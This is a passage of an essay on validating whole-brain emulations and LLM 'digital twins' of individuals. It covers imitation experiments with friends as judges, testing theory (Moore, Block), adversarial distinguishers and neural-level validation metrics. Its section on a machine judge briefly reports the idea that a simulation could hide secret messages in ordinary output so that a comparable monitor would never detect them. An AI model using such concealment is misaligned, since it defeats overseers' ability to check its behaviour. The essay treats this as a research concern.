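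The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. Imitators given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The same model without any personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. Hundreds of answers about a person's character, abilities and preferences therefore added almost nothing to accuracy.

Accuracy is a poor measure of individuality, though, because a model can score well by giving everyone a sensible middling answer. Peng and colleagues also calculated, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too. The average correlation was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone, so the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. Individual friends did little better at predicting the behaviour of the students who wore recorders, although the two tasks are too different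 to compare directly.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, explain how digital twins, which are LLMs that imitate particular people, can look accurate on average and still miss the individual. If someone shuffled the answers so that each person was assigned those of a stranger's twin, their average and spread would not change, but they would no longer provide any information about that person. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies, they found that twins could reproduce average human effects while providing little information about who differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal data improved some results but did not reliably solve the problem.

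On Sandberg and Bostrom's levels, these twins come closer to typical human behaviour than to individual behaviour. Park and colleagues' better results do not necessarily contradict this, because their survey asked about politics, religion and family, which people had also discussed in their interviews or other survey answers. Peng and colleagues' new studies often had no obvious link to the questions used to build the twins. Records probably help most when a new question resembles an old one.

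### Judges who knew the person

Three recent experiments used judges who knew the person being imitated. The earliest was *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025). Guo and colleagues showed the volunteer's friends the same kind of replies that strangers had seen. The newest, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), tested an imitation of the paper's lead author.

| Experiment | People imitated | Judges | Format | Result |
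|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 12 | 114 acquaintances, including some close relatives | Three-minute typed chats with the person or an imitator | Judges accepted the best imitator in 44% of chats and the real person in 71% |
| Guo and colleagues | 1 | 7 friends of at least three years' standing, excluding immediate relatives | Ranking of written replies to set questions | Judges ranked the real replies first most often |
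| Wellyanto and colleagues | 1 | 20 friends of 2 to 13 years' standing | Ten-minute typed chats with the person and an imitator together | Judges picked the real person in 13 rounds out of 20 |

Shi and colleagues' best imitator was a small language model fine-tuned on a person's messages and given a searchable store of summarised memories. The training cost less than five dollars. Larger models that had only instructions, a sample chat and the memory store did worse, and the best of them passed in 25% of chats. The judges took the real person for a machine in 29% of chats, so a perfect imitator in this experiment would have passed in about 71%.

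Even friends and siblings struggled, and being close to the person did not help judges who seldom exchanged messages with them. How often a judge texted the person predicted accuracy, as did experience with AI. A widow who knew her husband well but rarely wrote to him might therefore do badly in a typed test.

In Guo and colleagues' experiment, friends significantly preferred the real replies to those of the best imitator. Strangers had preferred one imitator to the volunteer, but friends found imitators of that type among the least convincing. It could look up the volunteer's opinions but lacked the fine-tuning that reproduced the volunteer's style. Strangers' preferences are therefore a poor guide to how friends will judge an imitator.

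Wellyanto and colleagues gave their system an unusually rich record: 434,085 messages from six platforms over more than a decade, a personality test, notes on the author's writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. In each round of the game, the judge, the real person and an impersonator discussed an invented emergency, such as a baby elephant stranded on the roof of a skyscraper. The judges did not know that a player might be a machine. In ten rounds, the system replaced the author and one of his friends played the impersonator. The judges identified the system as the author in seven of them.

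Neither result differs reliably from guessing. Friends made 13 correct choices out of 20, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 82% for their accuracy, so they may have been fooled completely or may have been able to recognise the author most of the time. If their true accuracy were 65%, an experiment would need about 85 independent rounds to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from guessing. The author was also answering two chats at once, which may have made him harder to recognise.

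The researchers had first tried the game with ten groups of three friends and no machine. Judges identified the right friend in only 17 of 30 rounds, which is also compatible with guessing. A friend pretending to be someone else is not a faithful copy of that person, so a test that cannot reliably detect the pretence lacks assay sensitivity, and an emulation's success in it would prove very little.

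The rules explain much of this. Players who asked personal questions unrelated to the topic forfeited the round's prize, because Wellyanto and colleagues thought that questions such as what the judge had given the person for a birthday would make the game too easy. Even so, some friends noticed faults. They complained of too many emojis, and one found it suspicious that an insult had gone unanswered, because the author would have pushed back. Another recognised the author when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The system received the same reference but did not follow up on it.

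None of the three experiments shows that an imitator can pass for long with people close to the person being imitated. Brunet found no published study in which judges had dealt with a clone for weeks or months. All three experiments used models that were small or are now outdated, so their results probably understate what an imitator could achieve today.

### What a scan would contain that records do not

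A defender of the friends-and-family test can reply that these imitators passed only because the tests were easy. The imitators rely on records, and no record covers a whole life. Longer conversations, private questions and unfamiliar situations would expose them, while an emulation could still draw on the person's memories and dispositions.

Some of the failures so far do not support this reply. Shi and colleagues' judges reliably exposed imitators by asking about recent events, such as the latest Super Bowl halftime show, or about the person's present surroundings. But an emulation from a brain scanned a year earlier would not know about last month's halftime show unless somebody had told it, while an imitator with access to the news would know. Engineers can also correct the imitators' overuse of emojis.

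Unrecorded memories are a more serious obstacle. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* puts the number of connections in a human brain at more than 100 trillion. At one byte each, they would fill more than 100 terabytes. The lead author in Wellyanto and colleagues' study sent about 169,000 of the messages in his archive. At an average of eight words each, those messages would fill less than ten megabytes, or about one ten-millionth as much.

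The comparison exaggerates the difference in useful information, because much of the wiring may be common to all human brains or have no effect on what the person would say or do. But a sufficiently detailed scan could preserve things that a man's messages may not reveal, such as what he whispered at a funeral, a tune he never played to anyone, or the panic he would feel in a fire.

A modest number of private questions could therefore separate an emulation from an imitator. Suppose the person and any faithful copy would answer 80% of them correctly, and an imitator could guess 20%. With 20 independent questions and a pass mark of 12, the faithful copy would pass about 99% of the time and the imitator about once in 10,000 attempts. Most of the tests described above contained no private questions, so their results do not show that an imitator would pass a test that included them.

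The calculation assumes that the answers are unrecorded, which is hard to guarantee. One of two people who share a secret may later mention it to a sister, just as a servant may have coached the Tichborne Claimant. The author's archive in Wellyanto and colleagues' study involved 2,949 other people, any of whom might hold records of their own. Such archives are also becoming easier to search. Wellyanto and colleagues note that in August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read a user's Apple messages. As more of a couple's life passes through such systems, a widow will have fewer good questions to ask.

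Records can also contain more than the person remembers. If a man has forgotten a dinner that his messages describe in detail, an imitator that recalled the menu would be less like him than an emulation that could not remember going. Comparing the imitator's answers with his own, recorded before the scan, would help to expose such errors.

New situations are harder to use than private memories because nobody knows the right answer. A daughter may have a strong opinion about how her father would behave in a flood, but if he was never in one, she is guessing too. Experimenters could record his reactions to unfamiliar problems before the scan and keep them out of any imitator's data, much as Park and colleagues withheld survey answers. Their results suggest the choice of problem would matter a great deal. Their imitators came within seven percentage points of people's own consistency on survey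 questions, but personal records gave them no advantage in games with real money.

A longer test might also help, but it could reject faithful copies. Brunet conjectures that if a system can be reset, knows it, and lets that affect its behaviour, it will eventually lack the caution and commitment of someone who must live with the consequences of their actions. An emulation would be as easy to reset as an imitator. If Brunet is right, family members might reject both after several months because of how the systems were run, rather than how accurately anyone had copied the brain.

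Even a system that correctly answered a widow's questions about private memories might not be running a model of her husband's brain. It could be a language model that already imitated his manner and had been given memories extracted from a scan of his brain. Nobody can yet read a memory from a scan, so this possibility is hypothetical. Still, correct answers would show only that information from his brain had reached the system, not that the system worked as his brain did.

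## Can any amount of behaviour settle what goes on inside?

A poor copy may pass as the person because the friends judging it get tired, forget things and miss differences. A perfect judge would know exactly what the person would have said and notice every departure from it. She could ask the copy any finite number of questions, on any subject, but could not look inside it. If even she cannot work out from the replies how the copy works, choosing better judges will not solve the problem.

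### Moore's unknown machine

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. Each machine had a finite number of states and moved between them according to its inputs. Moore proved that no finite experiment can pick out one such machine from among all possible ones, because some other machine would always have produced the same record and would behave differently later.

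Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that any finite set of tests has a longest test, with some number N of inputs. A faulty machine that behaves correctly for the first N inputs and wrongly from then on would pass every test in the set.

Suppose that friends of a woman called Anna plan to exchange 10,000 remarks with a copy of her. Let A be a machine that always answers as Anna would. Someone could turn it into a second machine, B, by adding a counter:

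B's reply to remark n = A's reply, if n ≤ 10,000

B's reply to remark n = something Anna would never say, if n > 10,000

None of the first 10,000 questions can expose B, however clever they are or however well they follow up on earlier answers, because every reply comes from A. A 10,001st question would expose B, but not a similar machine whose counter ran to 20,000. Counting to 10,000 takes only fourteen on-off switches.

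A flawed emulation might resemble B by accident, though nobody would build B except as a trick. If each new memory strengthened the emulation's synapses slightly too much, it might talk like Anna for a month and become confused after a year. Other faults might depend on what people said to it. Moore gave the example of machines that work like combination locks, and a copy of this kind might behave differently from Anna only after hearing five particular remarks in a particular order. With just 100 possible remarks, there would be ten billion such sequences, and trying them all at one a minute would take about 19,000 years.

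Moore's result also applies to Anna, the original. However many of her replies her friends have recorded, countless machines would fit the record but give different replies to whatever she was asked next. Engineers could read the emulation's whole program, which Moore did not allow his experimenters to do, but this would not help much if they could compare it only with a record of Anna's conversations.

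### Limiting the number of states

Conclusive tests do exist if the tester knows the largest number of states the machine could have. In the 1970s M. P. Vasilevskii and T. S. Chow independently found a systematic way to construct them. The tester needs a complete description of how the correct machine behaves, and must be able to return the machine under test to its starting state before each test.

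Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, illustrate the method with a coffee machine. It takes one-euro coins and has buttons for coffee, which costs one euro, espresso, which costs two, and tea, which it never dispenses. A tester has a model of the machine in which a second coin has no effect. The test that exposes this mistake has three parts:

1. Insert a coin, to reach a state that the model contains.
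2. Insert another coin and press "coffee", to explore what the machine might do from there.
3. Press "coffee" again, to find out which state it is now in.

The real machine delivers a second coffee, while the model predicts nothing will happen. To be sure of catching every mistake of this sort, the tester has to try every possible sequence in the second part, up to a length that depends on how many extra states the machine might have. If the coffee machine might have two extra states, the tester needs 112 tests.

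*Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) gives the general rate of growth. If the model has n states, the machine accepts I different inputs and the tester allows for e extra states, the number of tests grows in proportion to

n² × I^(e+1)

The table applies this formula to a model with 10 states and 20 possible inputs. The figures are rough because the formula leaves out a constant factor.

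| Extra states allowed | Tests | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 33 minutes |
| 2 | 800,000 | 9 days |
| 5 | 6.4 billion | 200 years |
| 10 | 2 × 10^16 | 650 million years |

Ten extra states is a very small allowance. Vaandrager and Melse point out that each additional yes-or-no variable in a machine can double its number of states. The brain is finite, so it has a limit too, but that limit is far too large to be useful.

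Testers can do better by making an assumption about where faults lie. Vaandrager and Melse assume that every state of the machine is within a few inputs of a situation that the tester already knows how to produce. They prove that several existing methods would then catch every fault, even if the machine had many more extra states. For Anna's copy, any fault would have to appear within a few remarks of some familiar situation. Machine B violates this assumption, because its fault is 10,000 remarks away. Kruger and colleagues cut the coffee machine's 112 tests to 12 by assuming that two of the buttons never lead anywhere new, but they note that someone who sees only the outside of a machine cannot check such assumptions. Anna's friends would have to rely on someone who knew how the copy had been built.

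The method's other requirements would also be unmet. Engineers could restart an emulation before each test, but nobody can restart Anna or write out a complete description of how she behaves.

### Turing's thousand years

In the 1950 paper that introduced his test, Alan Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-digit number, replied with another number within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the response to an untried number. He did not think even a thousand years of observation would be enough. Later writers extended the argument to the brain and called it "Turing's Wager". They argued that if observers cannot work out so small a program from its replies, nobody will work out a detailed mathematical model of a brain from behaviour in any reasonable time.

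Whole-brain emulation is an attempt to avoid this difficulty, because its builders would measure the brain's structure instead of guessing it from behaviour. Part of the difficulty returns in the friends-and-family test, because judges have to check the emulation from its replies alone.

Checking is easier than guessing, though. Suppose that somebody claims to have reproduced Turing's program. An experimenter could give both programs the same 300 numbers, chosen at random. If they disagreed about at least 1% of all possible numbers, the chance of seeing no disagreement would be at most

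0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

So 300 matches would be fairly strong evidence that the programs agree on more than 99% of numbers. Kruger and colleagues mention random testing of this kind as an alternative to a complete set of tests. It gives a weaker guarantee but takes far less work.

The guarantee covers only situations like those sampled, and nobody can draw a random sample from the years a copy of Anna has yet to live. Even if someone could, the untested 1% might include a fire or the death of a child.

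### Block's list of conversations

Machine B eventually misbehaves, but the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that never does so during the test. A person can type only a finite number of different texts in an hour, so in principle a large team could list every possible hour-long typed conversation and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might choose the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

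When a judge types a remark, the machine finds every conversation on its list that begins with that remark, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and continues in the same way. The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, but it only searches a list. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". In principle, programmers could make such a list for a longer test, or for a robot with cameras and limbs, as long as its sensors distinguish only a finite number of signals.

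In Block's thought experiment, the programmers can also use a theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology or physiology to work out exactly what she would say. They would then have a perfect simulation of her, but not an emulation. The program's only changing state would be its place in the list, so nothing in it would change the way her brain does.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. Even if this is right about intelligence, it does not help identify an emulation, because whether a system is an emulation depends by definition on its internal workings.

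A more obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Consider a test with only ten questions of 100 characters each. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the ten questions carry about 1,000 bits. That allows

2^1000 ≈ 10^301

different interrogations, and the list would need an entry for each. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Block considers an hour-long test with 100 sentences, each of which could be any of 10^15 meaningful ones, and arrives at 10^1500 conversations.

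He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. He also suggests ways to make it smaller, such as limiting the conversation to the 850 words of Basic English. The machine need not be perfect either, since real people misread questions, get bored and complain about the test. But he accepts that these changes only postpone the explosion in size.

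Behaviour can still serve as evidence because of how large the list would have to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes Block's machine as an objection to the view that behaviour is logically sufficient for having a mind. Supporters of the friends-and-family test can make the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence, just as a fingerprint is good evidence of who touched a glass even though two people could conceivably share one. If no list could be large enough, Anna's friends do not need to worry that her answers came from one.

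They do need to worry about more compact machines. Block describes three that don't use the list. One would calculate the movements of all the particles in a person's body, another would update a model of all the person's neurons, and the third would apply a theory of the person's psychology. If the theories were good enough, all three would reply as the person does. The second is essentially a whole-brain emulation, but the third need not represent any neurons. Imitators trained on messages are another compact alternative, and crude ones already exist.

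Ruling out the list also requires knowing something about the machine itself, even if only its size. The same is true of another of Block's examples, a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies because a person is at the other end. A loudspeaker secretly connected to the living Anna would pass any test her friends could devise, and they could rule out the trick only by examining the equipment.

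### The standard we apply to each other

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad agrees that behaviour cannot prove that a mind is present, but argues that we have never had better evidence. He distinguishes several levels at which a machine might be indistinguishable from a human being. The table lists three of these levels and what each would require of a copy of Anna.

| Level | What a machine must match to count as like us | What a copy must match to count as like Anna |
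|---|---|---|
| Verbal | Human conversation, as a pen pal would see it | Anna's conversation |
| Robotic | Also everything people can do with their bodies among real objects | Also how she cooks, drives and plays the piano |
| Neural | Also the internal workings of a human brain | Also measurements taken from her own brain |

Harnad favours the robotic level because he considers the verbal level too weak: a program might manipulate words without being able to connect them to the things they refer to. Nobody has ever observed another person's mind, and we credit our friends with minds because of how they act, without examining their brains. On this view, it would be arbitrary to demand more of a machine that behaved like them in every way for a lifetime.

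The argument is much weaker when the question is whether something is a copy of a particular person. Part of its force comes from the lack of anything further to check, since even a complete description of a friend's brain would not let us observe her mind. But outsiders could, at least in principle, measure the internal workings of both Anna and the copy to see whether they match, so it is not arbitrary to ask for that evidence.

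We also do not identify people mainly by their behaviour. A man recognises his wife at breakfast by her face and because he knows she slept beside him, not by questioning her. When such continuity is broken, people look for other physical evidence, as the courts did with Roger Tichborne's tattoos. A copy running on a computer has neither the person's face nor their continuous body, so we would have to rely on its behaviour more than we ever do with a living person.

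Harnad's step from testing talk to testing action is still useful, because Anna's family may know her by how she chops an onion or takes a bend too fast, and a typed conversation would test neither.

### Harder tests of behaviour

Better questions can make behaviour much stronger evidence. Twenty private questions could expose an imitator if the answers were recorded nowhere, but easy questions provide little evidence. If a faithful copy would give an acceptable answer 90% of the time and an imitator 85% of the time, ten acceptable answers would less than double the odds in favour of the faithful copy. A hostile questioner who knows how imitators work therefore provides far stronger evidence than a friend making conversation. But none of the first 10,000 questions can expose machine B, because its answers are exactly Anna's.

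Long observation can expose a system that contradicts itself or repeats its stories, and it gives slow faults time to develop. But it cannot come close to covering everything that might happen, because the number of possible interrogations grows exponentially with the number of questions. Twenty questions of 100 characters allow about 10^602 interrogations, the square of the number for ten.

Drugs and fatigue test a copy differently because they act directly on the brain, not only through what a person sees and hears. Before the scan, experimenters could record Anna after two glasses of wine and after a night without sleep. They could later make the corresponding changes to the emulation's modelled receptors and cells. If the model were accurate, it should become drunk or tired as she did, without being programmed to. An imitator has no modelled receptors, so its engineers would have to make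 it act drunk, and it might then behave like a typical drunk person instead of like Anna.

This test is no longer purely behavioural, because the experimenters have to know which parts of the model the alcohol should affect. A failure would also be hard to interpret. A model that included neurons' electrical signals but not their chemistry might speak exactly like the sober Anna but have nothing for alcohol to act on. Her family might consider it a good enough copy, while a doctor hoping to test medicines on it would not.

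Experimenters could make the test even harder by combining fatigue or drugs with unfamiliar problems like those Anna faced before the scan, because an imitator's records are unlikely to include many examples of Anna solving an unfamiliar problem after a sleepless night.

### A machine as the judge

A computer could search for differences far more thoroughly than any friend could. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in a comment on *Faithful simulation* (2016), an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The article is about how to instruct a powerful AI to scan a human brain and simulate it accurately enough that the simulation would not be insane. The brain is almost certainly chaotic, so an exact match is impossible and the AI needs a rule for deciding which differences are acceptable.

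Christiano started from the idea that a good model should be hard to tell from the original by its inputs and outputs alone. One system, the modeller, tries to produce behaviour like the original's. Another, the distinguisher, learns from examples to tell the model's behaviour from the original's, while the modeller learns to fool it. The two systems should be equally competent. Engineers already train some image generators this way. The distinguisher isn't biased towards accepting the copy, as a widow might be, and it can learn to detect differences that nobody thought to look for. Christiano also suggested showing it simulated measurements of the model's brain, though he doubted that this would help much.

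Writing p(y) for the probability that the original produces a particular record of behaviour y, and q(y) for the probability that the copy does, the best possible distinguisher picks whichever source is more likely to have produced y. If records from the two are equally common, its accuracy is

accuracy = ½ + ¼ × Σ |p(y) − q(y)|

where the sum covers every possible record. An accuracy of exactly 50% would mean that the copy gives every reply as often as the original does under the tested conditions. This is much more informative than a tie among bored friends. It is still only a fact about behaviour, though, and a distinguisher could approach this ideal only with a very large number of examples. One person's life supplies few of them.

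In a reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky (2016) called the approach promising but listed several ways it might fail. One is that an equally clever distinguisher might always detect the simulation, especially if the simulation takes shortcuts to run fast enough to be useful. Suppose Anna begins half of her replies with "well" and her copy begins 51% of them that way. About 15,500 replies would give a computer an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Her husband would not notice the difference or care about it. If faithful and unfaithful copies both fail the test, it cannot tell them apart.

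Yudkowsky thought this problem could probably be fixed, though perhaps not easily. The obvious remedy is to tell the distinguisher to ignore unimportant differences, but then somebody has to decide which differences are important. Yudkowsky observes that one could describe a brain as computing whether the number of synapse activations is odd or even. Nobody would want a copy to preserve that, but this judgement depends on what we value in a person and does not follow from the physics.

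Christiano agreed that a distinguisher that always wins would be a serious problem, and raised the opposite problem that a distinguisher may fail to detect a bad simulation. He gave the example of a simulation that hides a secret message in ordinary-looking output so well that no distinguisher of comparable ability could find it. The simulation would pass even though it is wrong, since the original sends no such message.

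Yudkowsky also worries that small errors might add up to an illness. Testers might compare small pieces of the simulated brain with real tissue and find no difference, even though the whole simulation had an 80% chance of developing schizophrenia. In his original article, he describes how this could happen if every simulated synapse released slightly too much serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. Errors in random directions largely cancel out, so for 10,000 synapses, each wrong by ε, they typically add up to about 100ε. If all the errors are in the same direction, they add up to 10,000ε.

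Running the whole brain would be the surest way to catch such an illness, but each run might create a person. Yudkowsky warns that an AI that ran millions of candidate brains for ten seconds each might create and kill millions of people. If emulations can be conscious, the same concern applies on a smaller scale to engineers who test a series of failed copies on a family and delete each one. Yudkowsky would therefore prefer to check individual neurons and synapses, and groups of them no larger than perhaps two interacting cortical columns (small cylinders of brain tissue). These local tests might miss a systematic error, but he thought it very possible that a simulation would be faithful if a reasonably intelligent tester could not detect any expected differences in how its columns behaved.

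## What do experts compare when they validate an emulation's internal workings?

Checking neurons and small groups of neurons, as Yudkowsky proposes, would be an early stage of structural validation. A full examination would go on to larger circuits and the whole brain, because a model can be right at one scale and wrong at the next. Researchers have not agreed on a procedure, and Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria as one of three field-wide problems. But neuroscientists' existing methods would cover four stages. In the table, a spike is the brief electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal to others.

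| Stage | Measured in the brain | Read from the model | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Synapses that people identify in microscope images | The connectome that software traced from the same images | Few missed or false synapses, with no pattern to the errors |
| Single neurons | Spikes of living cells in response to known currents | Spikes of the modelled cells in response to the same currents | A similar number of spikes at similar times |
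| Circuit activity | Spikes of many neurons at once | Spikes of the corresponding modelled neurons | Similar rates, intervals, correlations and patterns |
| Whole-brain states | Scans and scalp recordings during sleep, rest and tasks | The same signals, calculated from the modelled activity | Differences no larger than those between the person's own sessions |

### Wiring

Tracing software can miss real synapses and mark false ones. To estimate how often this happens, people carefully trace a sample of the tissue and compare the software's output with their version, which they treat as the correct answer, or ground truth. Suppose the sample contains 1,000 real synapses and the software marks 980, of which 950 are real. It has found 95% of the real synapses, and about 97% of the synapses it marked are real.

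Linssen and Koene point out that even rare errors may together cause harm, depending on how they are distributed and how robustly the brain stores information. Fifty missed synapses scattered at random might weaken many memories slightly. But if the software loses track of a thin branch, it misses every synapse beyond the break, and if it tends to overlook small synapses, it will distort every part of the brain in the same way. Checkers would therefore want to know which synapses the software misses, as well as how many.

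People and software trace the wiring from the same images, so neither can find what the microscope did not show. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest also testing the software on images of an artificial network whose exact wiring the testers know. Even a perfect wiring map would not show how strongly each synapse acts.

### Single neurons

To test a model of one neuron, an experimenter passes a known current into a living cell and records its spikes, then applies the same current to the model and compares the results. Laboratories can do this well, but only for a few cells at a time. For nearly all of Anna's neurons, experts could check the model only against cells of the same type from other people or animals.

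The most detailed models divide each neuron into thousands of small compartments. Merging compartments saves computing power, but according to Linssen and Koene the error grows gradually as more are merged. Modellers have no obvious point at which to stop and no established rule for how many compartments are enough.

The computer also introduces errors. It advances the model in small time steps, and if these are too long, neurons that should fire at slightly different times may fire together. Linssen and Koene note that this artificial synchrony gradually disappears as the steps get shorter. Engineers can test for it by halving the steps, although this typically doubles the amount of computation.

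Gutzen, von Papen and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducible Neural Network Simulations*, call a check of this kind verification, because it tests whether a program correctly carries out the modellers' equations, and use validation to mean testing whether the results match the real system. They also argue that building a network from validated neurons does not guarantee that the network is valid, because neurons interact in complicated ways and small changes in their properties can alter the network's behaviour.

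### Circuit activity

Linssen and Koene see no simple way to compare the activity of two large networks, so they propose combining several measures into an overall score. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Firing rate | How many spikes a neuron or group of neurons produces per second |
| Interspike intervals | The gaps between a neuron's successive spikes, which show whether it fires regularly, randomly or in bursts |
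| Correlations | How far the activity of different neurons rises and falls together, either at once or after a delay |
| Repeated spike patterns | Whether particular neurons fire again and again in the same order with the same delays |
| Synchrony | Whether many neurons fire at the same moment or at the same point in a shared rhythm |
| Responses | How activity changes after a stimulus, such as a flash of light, and how complex the change is |

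Comparing firing rates is not enough. For example, suppose experts record two neurons, A and B, in ten successive time windows, writing 1 for each window in which a neuron fires.

| Window | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, neuron A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain, neuron B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model, neuron A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
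| Model, neuron B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every neuron fires four times, so the rates match perfectly. The correlation between A and B is the average of their product, minus the product of their averages, divided by the product of their standard deviations (0.24 here):

brain: (0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4) / 0.24 = 1

model: (0 − 0.4 × 0.4) / 0.24 ≈ −0.67

Neurons A and B always fire together in the brain and never do in the model. If both connect to a third neuron that fires only when two spikes arrive at once, that neuron will fire four times in the brain and stay silent in the model. A measure that allowed for delays would also detect that B always fires one window after A in the model.

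Two neurons can also fire at the same rate but with different regularity. Gutzen and colleagues measure this by taking each pair of successive intervals, a and b, and averaging

3 × (a − b)² / (a + b)²

A neuron that fires every 10 milliseconds scores 0. A neuron whose intervals between spikes alternate between 2 and 18 milliseconds has the same average rate but scores 1.92. Completely random firing scores 1 on average.

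Gutzen and colleagues found such a difference when they compared two versions of a network of 1,000 simulated neurons. Both had the same wiring and input, but one ran on an ordinary computer and the other on SpiNNaker, a computer designed for modelling neurons. The table gives the difference between the two versions' averages, divided by the typical variation within each version, so 0 means equal averages. The first row comes from one state of the network, and each of the others is an average over five states.

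| Stage of development | Firing rate | Regularity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the main corrections | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| After more precise calculation | 0.08 | 1.28 | 0.07 |
| After a timing error was corrected | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

The first version looked excellent on regularity, although eight of its neurons sometimes fired 1,000 times a second because a number had grown too large for the computer to store. The second version looked excellent on rates and correlations but fired much too regularly. Averaging the three measures would make the two versions appear about equally good, so an overall score could hide the failure that matters most.

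Some measures can also match regardless of how the networks behave. Gutzen and colleagues calculated eigenvalues, which describe how much of the activity groups of neurons share. The average difference between the two versions was necessarily practically zero, because the eigenvalues of any correlation matrix average exactly 1. The largest eigenvalue, which did depend on the networks' behaviour, was considerably higher on SpiNNaker.

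Two networks can also contain similar proportions of fast and slow neurons even if different neurons are fast in each. Gutzen and colleagues therefore also compared the correlations pair by pair, on a scale where 1 means identical. Even the final version scored only about 0.2, compared with about 0.1 when they shuffled the neurons' labels. Similarly, a copy of Anna could have the right overall statistics but the wrong neurons responding to her sister's voice.

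### Whole-brain states and psychological tests

Nobody can record every neuron in a human brain, so at the largest scale experts have to use indirect signals. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen. An emulation has no scalp and may have no blood. Linssen and Koene mention finite blood oxygenation as something its builders might not want to reproduce. Experts would need a separate program to calculate what EEG or fMRI would have recorded from the modelled activity. If the result did not match Anna's recordings, the fault might be in that program rather than in the emulation.

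The emulation should at least fall asleep, wake up, and show the slow waves of deep sleep. Sandberg and Bostrom require this kind of basic activity at level 3 of their scale. Its absence would be a serious warning, but finding it is only weak evidence that the emulation is a faithful copy of Anna, because nearly every human brain produces it.

Experts would next give the emulation the psychological tests in Linssen and Koene's battery. In an N-back test, for example, a person watches a series of letters and responds whenever one matches the letter shown N places earlier. In the Stroop test, the word "red" may appear in green ink, and the person has to name the colour of the ink. Experts would compare the emulation's errors and reaction times with Anna's from before the scan. They would also have to establish how consistent each test is, perhaps by comparing the scores on its two halves.

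Psychological tests could expose faults that spike statistics miss, but Linssen and Koene do not know which tests are indispensable, which overlap or which are still missing. This is one reason they consider even a comprehensive battery insufficient. If the spikes differed but every psychological score matched, the emulation might have a hidden fault, or the difference might be harmless, since circuits with different components can produce nearly the same activity. Neuroscientists call this degeneracy.

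### How close a match should be

Anna's brain would not produce exactly the same spikes if she heard the same sentence twice. Gutzen and colleagues did not expect their two versions to match spike for spike, because the network was sensitive to tiny differences in calculation. Small disturbances can matter in living brains too. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it has sensed. They therefore require only that an emulation's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

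Experts can estimate how good a match to expect by measuring Anna more than once. Let r₁ be the correlation between two of her sessions and r₂ the correlation between two runs of the emulation. If the two share exactly the same stable pattern of activity, and everything else is independent noise, the average correlation between one of her sessions and one run of the emulation will be

noise ceiling = √(r₁ × r₂)

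This is the best score the emulation can be expected to reach. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, use the same form of correction but also allow for noise in the statistical mapping between a model's units and a brain's.

*The Healthy Brain Network Serial Scanning Initiative* reports that two fMRI measurements of the same person's functional connectivity correlated at 0.599 on average. Functional connectivity is how closely the activity of different brain regions rises and falls together. If an emulation varied as much between runs as a person does between scans, the ceiling on its expected correlation with the person would also be 0.599, so a score of 0.48 would be about 80% of the best possible. If its engineers averaged many runs until almost no noise remained, the emulation's reliability, r₂, would be close to 1 and the ceiling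 would rise to √0.599, or about 0.77.

Repeated scans of the same brain differ because of scanner noise as well as real changes in the brain. A poor scanner therefore lowers the ceiling, which is the level of agreement between scans that an emulation is expected to match. This weakens the test, because an emulation could reach the ceiling despite errors much larger than the brain's own noise.

Feather and colleagues propose a general standard for models of the brain. A model passes if it behaves like people or animals and its internal activity differs from a brain's no more than one brain's differs from another's. Researchers measure the differences between every pair of brains, then between the model and each brain, and test statistically whether the two sets of differences can be told apart. They can choose any measure of similarity, and each choice produces a different test.

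This is a reasonable standard for a model of brains in general, but a copy of Anna could pass it while resembling her no more than a stranger does. A suitable standard for her copy would use the differences between Anna's own sessions instead of the differences between people. The experts would also need a stricter statistical test. Feather and colleagues' rule requires that the test find no difference and that the model not be systematically further away than people are from one another. But a small study may miss a real difference, as it may when friends guess at chance level, so the experts would again need an equivalence test.

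### Neural fingerprints

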